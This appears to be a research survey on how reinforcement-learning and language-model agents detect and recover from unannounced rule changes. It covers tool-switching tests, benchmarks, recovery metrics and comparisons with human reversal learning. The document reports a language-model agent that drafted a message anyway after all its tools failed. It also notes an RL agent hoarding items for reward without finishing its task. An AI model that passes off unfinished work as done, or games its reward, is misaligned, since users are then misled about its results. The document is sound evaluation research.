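DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to stick with one group of tools. In one run it chose A at the start and kept using it after the correct group changed to B and then to C. When every A tool failed, it drafted a message anyway, using meeting times from a time-zone tool. Difficulty leaving B can't explain that failure, because the agent had never settled on B. In 12 of the 16 runs, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on B before the switch to C. Whenever it missed C in those runs, it went back to B, which is a perseverative error: a response that was right under the old rule but is wrong under the new one.

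### An instruction to switch after a failure

As a remedy, Ye tested an extra instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded, switch groups as soon as it fails, and avoid mixing groups within a request. Across all versions of the schedule, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which went from 0.25 to 0.32, or MiMo-V2.5, which went from 0.13 to 0.15. Each result with the instruction comes from eight runs.

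GPT-5.5's jump in score overstates its improvement, because the instruction bans mixing groups, which is exactly what the score penalises. The requests after the switch to C are better evidence. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 made no call to C in 18% of these requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made none in 36%. With the instruction, both figures fell to zero, but MiMo-V2.5's rose from 34% to 44%.

The instruction also suits this test unusually well because the working tools never fail, so a single failure from the current group proves that the rules have changed. In corridor A, the same advice would make an agent switch after every unlucky move. Ye suggests adding random tool failures as a next step.

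A clearer error message did not have the same effect. When Ye made failed tools report that they were temporarily unavailable, the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed, although this check used only five and four runs, respectively.

Ye also tried Claude Opus 4.8 in six runs. After the switch to C, it behaved like GPT-5.5, calling several groups and completing 99% of requests. The same broad patterns appeared in a second harness, with four runs for each of three models, so they don't seem to depend on one piece of software.

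### An independent test with newer models

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent gets 28 tools with meaningless names and has to learn what each does by trying it. It then faces five tasks, and between tasks the names of seven tools rotate among those tools. An episode counts as complete only if the agent solves all five tasks. Each model had 20 episodes per condition.

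Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with or without the rotation. Gemini 3.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 100% to 90% with the rotation, and the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 55% to 25%. Even the successful agents needed more actions. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 194 actions per episode with the rotation, compared with 116 without it.

Toh and colleagues emphasise that average completion falls from 93% to 3% under their hardest conditions, but most of that fall is not caused by a rule change. Replacing the tools' ordinary names with meaningless ones lowers the average to 32%, and adding only the rotation lowers it further to 23%. The 3% figure also includes the effects of random timeouts and a limit on the number of actions. In that combined condition, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but still solved an average of 2.85 tasks out of five.

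An agent could recover from the rotation more quickly by following a chain of tool names. If the name that used to read files now lists network connections, the agent can next call the name that used to list network connections. Repeating this step leads to the file reader after at most six extra calls, and would add about 4 calls to an average task. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 extra actions per task and Claude Sonnet 5 about 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the chain no more often than expected by chance.

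This is good evidence that the agents recovered by searching, not by deduction. It is weaker evidence about software updates, which seldom rotate names in a cycle. The comparison with 4 calls is somewhat harsh because it assumes the agent already knows all 28 tools, and the two models had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of them by the end of the first task.

Toh and colleagues also gave four models notes that they could edit and keep between tasks. With the rotation, completion rose by an average of 14 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with the notes than without them. Notes can become outdated, as a replay buffer can. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that few systems track tool versions or check stored tool records against the current interface.

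### Changes that produce no error

When a tool change makes an agent's calls invalid, operators can leave much of the detection to a simple program. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on tools whose parameters or descriptions had changed but which still did the same job. An automatic validator could detect 65 of the 67 failures these changes caused in the final runs.

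A validator doesn't help when a tool's answer has changed but the call is still valid. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an updated sum function that returns a more accurate result, which no longer matches totals already stored in a ledger. It also cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. In one ScrambleToolBench run, Qwen 3.6 27B's search command began running a different tool and returned empty results. The agent kept calling it with new search patterns, as if the files were hard to find.

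An agent that knows about a quiet change can still repair its work badly. Chen and colleagues studied 73 programming tasks built around documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In their main test, which covered all the possible repairs, checking the program on typical inputs missed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release notes to exercise the changed behaviour, cut this to 6.5%.

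The extra input was less reliable when models wrote whole programs. Among GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs that ran without errors, it reduced the share that passed only from 71% to 48%, though there were few of them. An agent that has revised its strategy should therefore test the behaviour that changed, since a clean run on an ordinary case is weak evidence that the repair worked.

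## Measuring detection, performance drop and recovery

The experiments described so far are hard to compare because researchers measured results differently. Some counted the steps an agent took to reach 95% of its final score, others only plotted reward curves, and several reported a detector's delays without its false-alarm rate. A fair comparison needs the same procedure and formulas for every agent.

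### A test protocol

1. Divide the rule changes into a development set and a test set. Tune thresholds, learning rates and other settings only on the development changes and on runs without a change.
2. Train each agent under the original rules until it meets a stated criterion. In the corridor, this could be an average of at most 11.3 moves over 1,000 trips.
3. Make two copies of the trained agent and give both the same random seed. Draw a change point at random, then change the rules for one copy and leave them alone for the other.
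4. Tell a third copy about the change when it happens, and train a fresh agent from scratch under the new rules.
5. Run all of them for the same length of time after the change, and record every alarm and score.
6. Repeat with new seeds and change points, and report every run.

The change point should be random because an agent or its designer can exploit a fixed one. When Goel and colleagues tested a planning agent in NovelGridworlds, the change always came in the sixth of ten episodes. In the simplest random schedule, the change has the same small chance of occurring on each trip until it happens, so the agent can't use elapsed time to predict it. If the experimenter instead picks one of the next 1,000 trips with equal probability, an agent that reaches trip 990 without a change can be sure the change is close.

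An experiment in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the need for an unchanged copy. Agents trained for 250 episodes to find a goal in a 30-by-30 grid, then continued for another 150 after a change. One change rounded the numbers that the agent used to pick its action. PPO had a lower average success rate after this change than in the runs without a change, even though its rate rose from 0.73 before the change to 0.81 after it. PPO was still improving at episode 250, so a before-and-after comparison alone would make the change look harmless or even helpful.

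Comparing the copy that is told about the change with the ordinary copy separates detection from the rest of the task. If the informed copy recovers after 20 trips and the ordinary copy takes 60, the lack of an announcement added 40 trips to the recovery. If the aim is to isolate detection, the announcement should give only the time of the change. Singh and colleagues gave their language-model agents a description that also identified what had changed.

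Comparing the adapting agent with a fresh agent, trained only under the new rules, shows whether the old training helps or hinders. The fresh agent's final score also estimates what is achievable under the new rules, but the estimate will be too low if that agent trains badly.

### The formulas

Let ν be the last step under the old rules, v the first step at which the agent could observe the change, and a the step of the first alarm at or after v. J(t) is the agent's expected score at time t, which researchers estimate over several episodes, and J* is the best achievable score under the new rules. H is how long researchers follow the agent after the change.

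In the example column, a corridor agent raises an alarm on its 15th move after change 1. It keeps using A for 59 trips while it relearns, then switches to B on the 60th. The figures for false alarms and missed changes come from a larger made-up set of runs.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | a − v | 14 moves |
| False alarms per step | Alarms while no rule has changed ÷ steps while no rule has changed | 3 ÷ 30,000 = 0.0001 |
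| Missed changes | Runs with no alarm by v + ℓ ÷ runs in which the agent could observe the change | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |
| Immediate drop | J just before the change − J just after it, with learning frozen | 8.9 moves |
| Recovery time | Smallest n at which J(ν + n) reaches J* − ε and stays there for k evaluations | 60 trips |
| Area lost | Σ [J* − J(t)] from t = ν + 1 to ν + H | 59 × 3.3 ≈ 197 moves |
| Final performance | Average J over the last k evaluations | 16.7 moves per trip |

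False alarms should include alarms in the unchanged copies as well as those before each change. Alarms between ν and v need a separate count because they come after the rule change but can't be a response to it.

The deadline ℓ matters because a detector that raises occasional false alarms will eventually raise one after any change, and without a deadline that alarm would count as a detection. Gerogiannis and colleagues use such a deadline in their analysis of DARLING and count a later alarm as a failure of the detector.

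Recovery time requires k good evaluations in a row so that one lucky episode doesn't count as recovery. The tolerance ε allows for an agent that still explores a little, but it has to be small. In the corridor, with a tolerance of four moves, an agent that never leaves A would immediately count as recovered, because A is only 3.3 moves slower than B.

Area lost combines how far the score falls with how long it stays down. When J* is exact, area lost equals the dynamic regret since the change.

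### Which score counts as recovered

After change 1, the corridor agent's average trip rises from 11.1 moves to 20. The best route now takes 16.7 moves, so adapting can remove at most 3.3 of the 8.9 added moves.

*Tracking Drift* (2026) defines recovery time as the number of steps until performance returns to its pre-change level. After change 1, the corridor agent could never reach that level, however well it adapted. The paper also compares the area under the reward curve with that of a run without changes. In the corridor, this comparison would show a loss of 5.6 moves per trip even for a perfect agent.

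Measuring recovery against the agent's own final score causes a different error. An agent that stays in A forever has a final score of 20 moves, which it reaches on its first trip after change 1, so it would count as having recovered immediately.

A better measure is the share of the avoidable loss that the agent has won back:

share recovered = [J(t) − J_old] / [J* − J_old],

where J_old is the old policy's score under the new rules. An agent that averages 18.3 moves after change 1 has recovered (20 − 18.3)/(20 − 16.7), or about half. If J* and J_old are nearly equal, the old policy is still good and there is almost nothing to recover.

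J* is often unknown. Researchers can instead use the best score that any agent in the test reached under the new rules, including the fresh agent and the agent they told about the change. This score may be below the true optimum, so they should state where it came from.

### Three sets of measures compared

Balloch and colleagues built four measures into NovGrid. Goel and colleagues defined three for NovelGridworlds, in addition to the usual scores on the original task. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed five in *NovelGym*, a later grid-world environment.

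| What it measures | NovGrid | NovelGridworlds | NovelGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill before the change | – | Steps and success rate on the original task | Pre-novelty asymptotic performance |
| Immediate effect | Resilience | – | Novelty impact |
| Score after one episode of learning | One-shot adaptive performance | – | – |
| Time to relearn | Adaptive efficiency | – | Time to adapt |
| Final score | Asymptotic adaptive performance | Success rate after more training | Asymptotic adaptation performance |
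| Length or cost of the solution | – | Reaction performance; steps | Post-adaptation efficiency |
| Detection | – | Detection rate | – |

Adaptive efficiency and time to adapt both measure how long the agent trains after the change before it converges. The two asymptotic measures after the change also match, except that NovGrid subtracts a random agent's score.

Resilience and novelty impact both measure the immediate effect of a rule change, but against different baselines. Resilience is the old policy's score under the new rules minus a random agent's score, so higher is better. Novelty impact is the agent's score before the change minus its score just after, so lower is better. Suppose a strong agent scores 0.9 before a change and a weak one 0.5, both score 0.3 after it, and a random agent scores 0.1. Both agents have a resilience of 0.2, but the novelty impact is 0.6 for the strong agent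 and 0.2 for the weak one.

Balloch and colleagues' test with the switched keys shows why one-shot performance is useful. The PPO agent had a resilience of only 0.05, but it scored 0.22 after one episode of learning and eventually reached about 0.8.

Reaction performance is the total cost of the agent's actions after the change divided by the total cost before it. After change 1, this ratio would be 1.5 for a perfect corridor agent and 1.8 for one that stayed in A. In one NovelGridworlds task, the planning agent's ratio was 1.80 when fences blocked the way. We can't judge whether that was a good result without knowing the lowest cost achievable after the change.

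The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. In one NovelGym test, the agent suddenly needed an axe to break trees. A hybrid agent, which followed a symbolic plan and used PPO to learn its way around failed actions, adapted in about 68,000 steps, compared with 114,000 for PPO alone. It also succeeded slightly more often. But the hybrid's solution took about 117 steps longer than it had before the change, while PPO's took only 63 longer. (This assumes that the published figures are time after minus time before. The formula in the paper has the opposite order, but agents that found a shortcut have negative values, and the paper marks lower values as better.)

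Goel and colleagues write that the hybrids adapted faster after every change in NovelGym, but in their own figures, one hybrid took 252,000 steps to adapt when the crafting table caught fire, while PPO alone took 127,000. The adaptation time after a chest offered a shortcut is also misleading. It is listed as exactly 24,000 steps for both agents that trained on this change, but their success rate had hardly fallen, so the number is only the fixed length of their extra training.

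Measuring only reward can miss a drop in task performance. In one NovelGridworlds test, the agent began to receive two items instead of one whenever it broke an object. Its total reward rose, but its success rate at crafting a bow fell from 92% to 29%. Goel and colleagues suggest that it was hoarding ingredients, which earned 10 points each, without finishing the task.

### Runs that never recover

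Some runs never reach the recovery target, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose researchers test two agents on change 1, with five runs each, and follow every run for 1,000 trips after the change. The table gives the recovery times in trips.

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean of recovered runs | Median of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
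| X | 100 | 150 | 500 | Never | Never | 250 | 500 |
| Y | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 300 | 300 |

X has the better mean over recovered runs, although it failed to recover in two runs and Y recovered in every run. If run 3 had also failed, X's mean would have improved to 125.

The median includes the failed runs because it depends only on the order of the runs, and failed runs rank last. Y has the lower median, at 300 trips compared with 500. If three of the five runs had failed, the median would be "more than 1,000 trips", and researchers should report it that way.

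Another option is to count each failure as 1,000 trips, which gives X a mean of 550. This is reasonable if every agent has the same limit, but the result depends on that limit. With a limit of 5,000 trips and the same two failures, X's mean would be 2,150.

A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet recovered after each number of trips, which gives more information than any single average.

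| Trips since the change | X not yet recovered | Y not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 100% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
| 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 400 | 60% | 0% |
| 500 | 40% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0% |

X is ahead for the first 200 trips, which could matter to an operator who replaces any agent that hasn't recovered by then. Y is clearly safer over a longer period.

The Kaplan-Meier method can still use runs that end early, for example because a computer crashes. At each recovery, it multiplies the curve by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of unrecovered runs that researchers are still following just before that moment, and d is the number that recover at that moment. If X's run 4 had stopped at trip 300, only two runs would have remained when run 3 recovered at trip 500, and the curve would have fallen from 60% to 60% × (1 − 1/2) = 30%. The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated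 to recovery, which would be false if the agent's bad behaviour caused the crash.

Five runs are too few to measure the failure rate well. Two failures in five give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%.

Published averages often hide runs that never recover. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* counts an unrecovered run as 150 episodes, the full length of its test, and a run that needed no recovery as zero. PPO's mean recovery time after the rounding change was exactly 30 episodes, which could come from four runs that needed no recovery and one that never recovered.

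Detection delays can also mislead, because they cover only the runs in which the detector found the change. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a detector that tested raw returns found a reward change after 18,424 episodes in one of three runs and missed it in the other two. The paper reports the number of detections along with the delay, which alone would not show the two misses.

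### Common faults

Some studies start counting the detection delay before the agent could have noticed anything. If the corridor agent visits B every 100 trips, it will wait 50 trips on average before it can observe change 2. This wait depends on how the agent explores, not on how well its detector works. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) counts from the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. This doesn't work in corridor A, where moves could fail even before the change, so the count there should begin with the first move in A after the change.

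Researchers should also report the wait, v − ν, because otherwise the evaluation doesn't penalize an agent for rarely exploring. In the extreme case, which *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* calls dormant drift, the agent's experience is the same with or without the change, so v never occurs.

A short detection delay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. In the cooperative study, two agents learned a task together, and either the reward or the colours of the landmarks changed after 20,000 episodes. A detector that tested a moving average of returns raised an alarm an average of 104 episodes after the reward change and 52 after the colour change. But it had already raised about 300 alarms in each run before the change, or one every 67 episodes. If alarms came at random at that rate, the first one after a change would take 67 episodes on average, even if the detector did not respond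 to the change.

The paper's own detector, PPR, took about 250 episodes to detect the reward change. This detection was slower but much more convincing, because PPR had raised only about 11 alarms in the previous 20,000 episodes. The detection rate in NovelGridworlds does not account for false alarms, so an agent that raised an alarm in every episode would score 100%, as the planning agent did.

To test whether a detector responds to a rule change, researchers can measure how long each unchanged copy in the protocol takes to raise its next alarm after the rules change for its twin. If these waits are about as long as the delays after real changes, the detector isn't responding to the change. Mittag and colleagues' matched-time scoring applies the same idea to anomaly scores.

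Tuning a detector's threshold on the changes used to test it makes the detector look better than it is. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* chose PPR's settings as a compromise between speed and false alarms. It compared them with four alternatives on three runs, and took PPR's reported delay of 262 episodes for the colour change from the same runs. Three of the alternatives had delays of 142 to 1,100 episodes and the fourth never raised an alarm, so the choice of settings greatly affected the result. The reward-change result came from other runs and is probably fairer. Mittag and colleagues avoid the problem by setting every threshold on data without anomalies.

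Drops are also hard to compare when agents start with different levels of skill, as in the HackAtari comparison between DQN and human beginners. The same problem affects recovery in the grid-world experiments with the rounding change, which used a recovery target of 0.90 for every agent even though average success rates before the change were 0.96 for DQN, 0.81 for A2C and 0.73 for PPO. After a drop, DQN could therefore count as recovered while still below its old level, but PPO had to rise well above its own.

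Training every agent to the same criterion largely solves this. If one agent can't reach it, researchers can test an earlier saved version of the stronger agent whose score matches the weaker agent's, though that version will have had less training. Either way, they should report the scores before and after the change, because agents or tasks can rank differently depending on whether the drop is measured in points or percent, as they did in the AGNI tests.

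Averaging scores over recent episodes can hide the immediate drop almost completely. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, each score is an average over the last 50 episodes, so one new episode can move it by at most 0.02. When a change shifted the agent's view by one cell, DQN's measured immediate drop was only 0.016, but its success rate later fell to an average low of 0.17. Freezing the agent and testing it over many episodes under each set of rules would have shown the real drop.

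The same paper combines its measures into a single shift adaptation score:

√(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec/H)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)].

Z_final is the average score after the change, adjusted towards the average before it, and Z_end is the score at the end of the test. T_rec is the recovery time, and Δ_rec is the rise from the lowest score to Z_end. Because a larger rise reduces the penalty for slow recovery, a deeper fall can improve the combined score. For example, an agent that never recovers, with Z_final = 0.7, Z_end = 0.6 and a lowest score of 0.5, has a combined score of 0.48. If it had briefly fallen to 0.1 and the other values had stayed the same, its combined score would be 0.54. The paper recommends reporting the separate measures alongside the combined score, and they are the safer basis for comparing agents.

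## Human reversal learning and set shifting as yardsticks

An agent's recovery can also be compared with people's, since psychologists have long studied how people cope with unannounced rule changes. Their studies mostly use two kinds of task. In reversal learning, the rewarded and unrewarded options swap. In set shifting, the person has to switch from one rule for responding to another. The screen looks the same before and after the change, so the person can detect it only from the feedback.

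### Reversal learning, trial by trial

In the deterministic version of reversal learning, one option always wins and the other always loses, until they swap. A person who knows this needs only one error to detect the change. In the probabilistic version, the better option sometimes loses, so a single loss isn't enough to show that the options have swapped.

*Feasibility of the Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task as an Outcome Measure* describes a typical procedure:

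1. The participant chooses between two identical animals in different places on a screen. The correct place gives a coin 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time.
2. Once the participant has chosen correctly on 8 of 10 consecutive trials, the correct place switches without warning.
3. The participant continues until they again choose correctly on 8 of 10 trials. The experimenters stop the test if either stage takes more than 50 trials.

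The number of trials a participant needs in each stage is called trials to criterion. Errors after the switch are either perseverative, when the participant continues the old choice, or regressive, when the participant returns to it after trying the new one. *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* also measures how often people repeat a choice after a win (win-stay) and change it after a loss (lose-shift).

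Studies define perseveration differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Suppose a participant's first ten choices after a reversal are three wrong, two right, one wrong and four right. By the definitions above, that is three perseverative errors and one regressive error. *Behavioral measures of impulsivity and compulsivity in adolescents with nonsuicidal self-injury* counts every wrong choice after the reversal as a perseveration, for a total of four. The depression study counts only runs of two or more errors, so it would ignore the single later error.

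People can recover from a reversal very quickly. In *Evidence of absence*, a study of traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia, participants' accuracy fell from 90% to below 10% at the reversal and returned to its old level within two trials. But they also reacted to misleading losses, with accuracy of only 30% to 40% on the next trial, when the old choice was still correct. In change-detection terms, they had a short delay and many false alarms, which may be a sensible tradeoff if reversals are common compared with misleading losses.

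### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The card-sorting test requires participants both to find a rule and to abandon one. Each card shows one to four symbols of a single shape and colour. The participant matches it to one of four key cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether the match was right or wrong. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape. The participant still matches the next card by colour and is wrong. They try number and are wrong again, then try shape and are right. The first error is perseverative because it follows the old rule. The second is a necessary part of the search for the new rule. *Age effects on EEG correlates of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* calls such errors "efficient" and separates them from errors of distraction, although both count as non-perseverative.

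*Poor Cognitive Flexibility in Eating Disorders* (Tchanturia, Davies and colleagues, 2012) reports scores for 199 healthy women aged 18 to 55. The test had up to six categories (runs of ten correct matches) and 128 cards. The table compares the women's averages with those of a perfect player who can't foresee the rule changes. The comparison is approximate because it assumes that every card matches a different key card under each rule, while some cards in the real test match on two features.

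| Score | Healthy women | Perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| Categories completed | 5.9 | 6 |
| Trials to finish the first category | 13.1 | 11 |
| Perseverative errors | 8.3 | 5 |
| Other errors | 9.2 | 3.5 |

Even a perfect player makes five perseverative errors, one at each rule change, so only about three of the women's average of 8.3 were avoidable. An agent that makes six is one error above the minimum and 2.3 below the women's average.

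### Learning sets

People come to these tasks with years of practice at working out what someone wants from them. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed how much such practice can matter by giving monkeys a long series of problems. Each problem lasted a few trials and used a new pair of objects, one of which hid food.

At first, the monkeys learned each problem slowly. After several hundred problems, they were nearly always right from the second trial on. The first trial was necessarily a guess, but its outcome showed which object to choose afterward. The monkeys had learned to repeat a choice that won and switch after one that lost, a strategy that worked with objects they had never seen. Harlow called this a learning set. When he gave monkeys a series of reversals, they also learned to switch after a single error.

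Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents in much the same way. An agent trained on only one fixed task is more like one of Harlow's monkeys on its first problem.

### How people adjust

The simplest account of reversal learning is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which updates the value V of the chosen option after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate, α, sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is 1/(1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂))), where a larger β makes the choice less random.

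Suppose option 1 has a value of 0.8 and option 2 a value of 0.2 when they swap, and β = 2.5. The table shows the probability of choosing option 1 after it fails several times in a row.

| Failures since the reversal | V₁ if α = 0.5 | Chooses option 1 | V₁ if α = 0.1 | Chooses option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.80 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 62% | 0.72 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.65 | 75% |
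| 3 | 0.10 | 44% | 0.58 | 72% |

With the low rate, the probability falls below 50% only after 14 failures. With the high rate, a single misleading loss makes the person much more likely to abandon a good option. No fixed rate avoids both problems, just as no fixed window did for the corridor agent.

The main accounts of how people adjust describe how they might vary their learning rate. Yu and Dayan (2005) distinguish expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of familiar signals, from unexpected uncertainty, which arises when outcomes suggest that the situation itself has changed. In corridor A, where one move in ten is expected to fail, five failures in a row would create unexpected uncertainty. Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals the first kind with acetylcholine and the second with noradrenaline.

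Behrens and colleagues (2007) tested whether people learn faster when rules change often. Participants chose between two options whose chances of reward stayed constant in one phase and switched repeatedly in another. The learning rate fitted to their choices was higher in the volatile phase, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, tracked their estimates of volatility.

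Nassar and colleagues (2010) looked at adjustment from one trial to the next. Their participants predicted the next number in a noisy series whose average occasionally jumped. The participants' learning rates rose after a surprising number and then declined as evidence built up. A simplified version of their model is

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)/(n + 1),

where Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred and n is the number of observations since the last one. Suppose a person has seen nine numbers, predicts 100 and then sees 150. If they take this for noise (Ω = 0), the rate is 0.1 and their next prediction is 105. If they think a change is 90% likely, the rate is 0.91 and they predict 145.5. This achieves much of what an alarm and a restart would, but without a yes-or-no decision.

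Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed that such strategies arise because dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex over many tasks, until the network's activity can carry out a faster learning procedure of its own. They showed that a recurrent network trained this way, much like RL², could solve new problems like Harlow's after one trial, though this doesn't establish that the prefrontal cortex works the same way.

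These accounts mostly concern different questions, so they can be compatible. A network like the one Wang and colleagues describe could learn to raise its learning rate after a surprise, as Nassar and colleagues observed people doing.

### Language models sort the cards

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version of the test to three language models that accept images. The models received each card as a picture or as text, and answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. Each model did ten runs per condition. The researchers also tested 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 35, who sorted cards on a web page.

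| Player | Cards | Answer | Categories completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | On screen | – | 4.73 | 6.87 | 2.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text | Reasoned | 5.00 | 6.30 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | Reasoned | 4.80 | 6.80 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | Text | Reasoned | 4.60 | 7.60 | 2.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Images | Reasoned | 4.80 | 7.20 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Images | Reasoned | 2.90 | 7.40 | 12.30 |
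| GPT-4o | Images | Reasoned | 2.50 | 7.60 | 11.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Images | Direct | 0.10 | 1.70 | 40.00 |

When the models reasoned before answering, all three did about as well as people on the text version of the task, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the image version. When they answered directly, none averaged more than half a category on either version.

The number of perseverative errors means little on its own. Gemini 1.5 Pro (bottom row) made the fewest in the table because it almost never learned a rule to persist with.

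The claim that Claude surpassed people also needs care, because both scored close to the maximum. Completing six categories would normally take at least 65 trials (60 correct matches and five errors), one more than the test allows. A score of 5.00 is therefore normally the highest possible, and the test was too easy to measure how much better than people the model might be.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, made the test harder for ten newer models. The easy version has the usual three rules, each used twice, and the hard version adds background colour as a fourth. Some hard versions also include ambiguous cards, which match the same option on several features. "Correct" feedback on such a card fits more than one rule, so the player has to combine feedback from several cards. The ambiguous cards can be either only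 the first card under a new rule or all the cards after it.

The rule changes after five correct matches in a row, and the score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took. One error before five correct matches gives 5/6, or 0.83. An unfinished rule scores zero, and the final score is the average over all the rules.

Eleven people averaged 0.782 across the easy and hard versions in text and image formats. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on text. They generally did worse on images, whereas the format made only a small difference to people. Most of the weaker models' errors on images came after they had found the right rule, so these errors differ from those caused by being slow to notice a change. The models drifted away from the right rule or went back to one that feedback had eliminated.

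The short run of five may have let people predict the changes. If every new rule differs from the last, a player who reasons perfectly but doesn't anticipate changes would average about 0.79 on the easy version. People averaged 0.815 on its text form, and 0.859 when they could see their earlier moves. Perhaps some of them counted to five and switched before getting feedback that the rule had changed, although repeated rules or ambiguous cards could also explain the higher scores. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* avoids this problem in a reversal task by varying the required number of correct responses between 10 and 15.

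### Predicting people and behaving like them

Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. It was meant to predict what people do and to stand in for them when researchers design studies. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), who did not build Centaur, tested whether it also adapts as people do when it makes its own choices.

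A model can predict a person's choices accurately but behave differently when it makes its own. Suppose a person chooses option 1 for 52 trials and option 2 for the next 48. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same model does the task itself, it never switches, because it always repeats its own last choice.

In the reversal task, option 1 gave a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gave one 20% of the time, and these probabilities swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama 3.1, the general-purpose model it was built from. But when Centaur played the task itself, it reversed more weakly than Llama did, and in some of its 32 runs it never switched.

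Namazova and colleagues generated the recorded choices in that task with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, using a learning rate of 0.5, instead of collecting them from people. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much Centaur differs from people, though it does show that Centaur often fails to reverse, which people generally manage.

Their card-sorting test provides a better human comparison because it used data from 375 students. Centaur made substantially more perseverative errors than the students, and also more set-loss errors, in which a player abandons a rule that has just worked. Centaur had not been fine-tuned on this task, so this was also a harder test of whether its training carries over.

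### Finding the change in AutumnBench

Card sorting has only a few possible rules, and the player knows what they are. In AutumnBench, the set of tests in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, players must discover the rules first. It has 43 small grid worlds with moving or reacting objects. In the change-detection task, the player explores a world freely, with no reward, and can reset it at any time. The player then enters a version in which one rule will change, announces when they have seen the change, and picks the first frame that shows it.

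Choosing the exact frame or the one before it scores 1, and any earlier frame scores 0. If the change first shows at frame t\* and the player picks a later frame t, the score is

1.377/(1 − xe^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t/t\*.

If the change shows at frame 20, an answer of frame 30 scores 0.89, frame 40 scores 0.71 and frame 60 scores 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the answer. Answering ten frames late lowers the score by 0.11 if the change shows at frame 20, but by less than 0.01 if it shows at frame 100.

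The benchmark tested 517 people and several language models on three kinds of task. Across all three, people scored 90.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model overall, averaged 39.9%. The model did worst on change detection, scoring 19.8%, about what a player would get by always picking a frame long after the change. People also beat the models on change detection.

The benchmark set the human score for each problem at the 80th percentile of about 20 people's scores, to reduce the effect of participants who made little effort. If 5 of 20 people solved a problem perfectly and the other 15 scored zero, the human score would be 100%, although the average would be 25%. Each model had only one attempt. The human score of 90.2% is a reasonable estimate of what capable, attentive people can do, but it exaggerates the gap between a model and a typical participant.

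The task also tests exploration, because a changed rule may show only after a particular action. An agent acting at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of attempts on average, but never in two of the worlds. An agent with access to each world's true program still scored below people. It compared the old and new rules under random actions, so even with perfect knowledge of the rules, it might not try the action that revealed the change.

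In an earlier round with three models, people also explored differently from the models. Resets, which let the player repeat an experiment from the same starting point, and deliberate waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions. The two combined made up about 2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. The models also tended to keep relying on learned rules even after recognising evidence against them, especially when predicting hidden parts of a frame.

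### When the comparison is fair

Whether a person's lifetime of experience makes a comparison with an agent unfair depends on the question. That experience is relevant if an operator wants to know whether a person or an agent would cope better with a changed control panel. But it gives the person a large advantage if a researcher wants to know which learning method is more efficient. The people in the HackAtari study were new to the games but had dealt with changed rules before, so an agent trained on many changing tasks is a closer match for them than one trained on a single fixed game.

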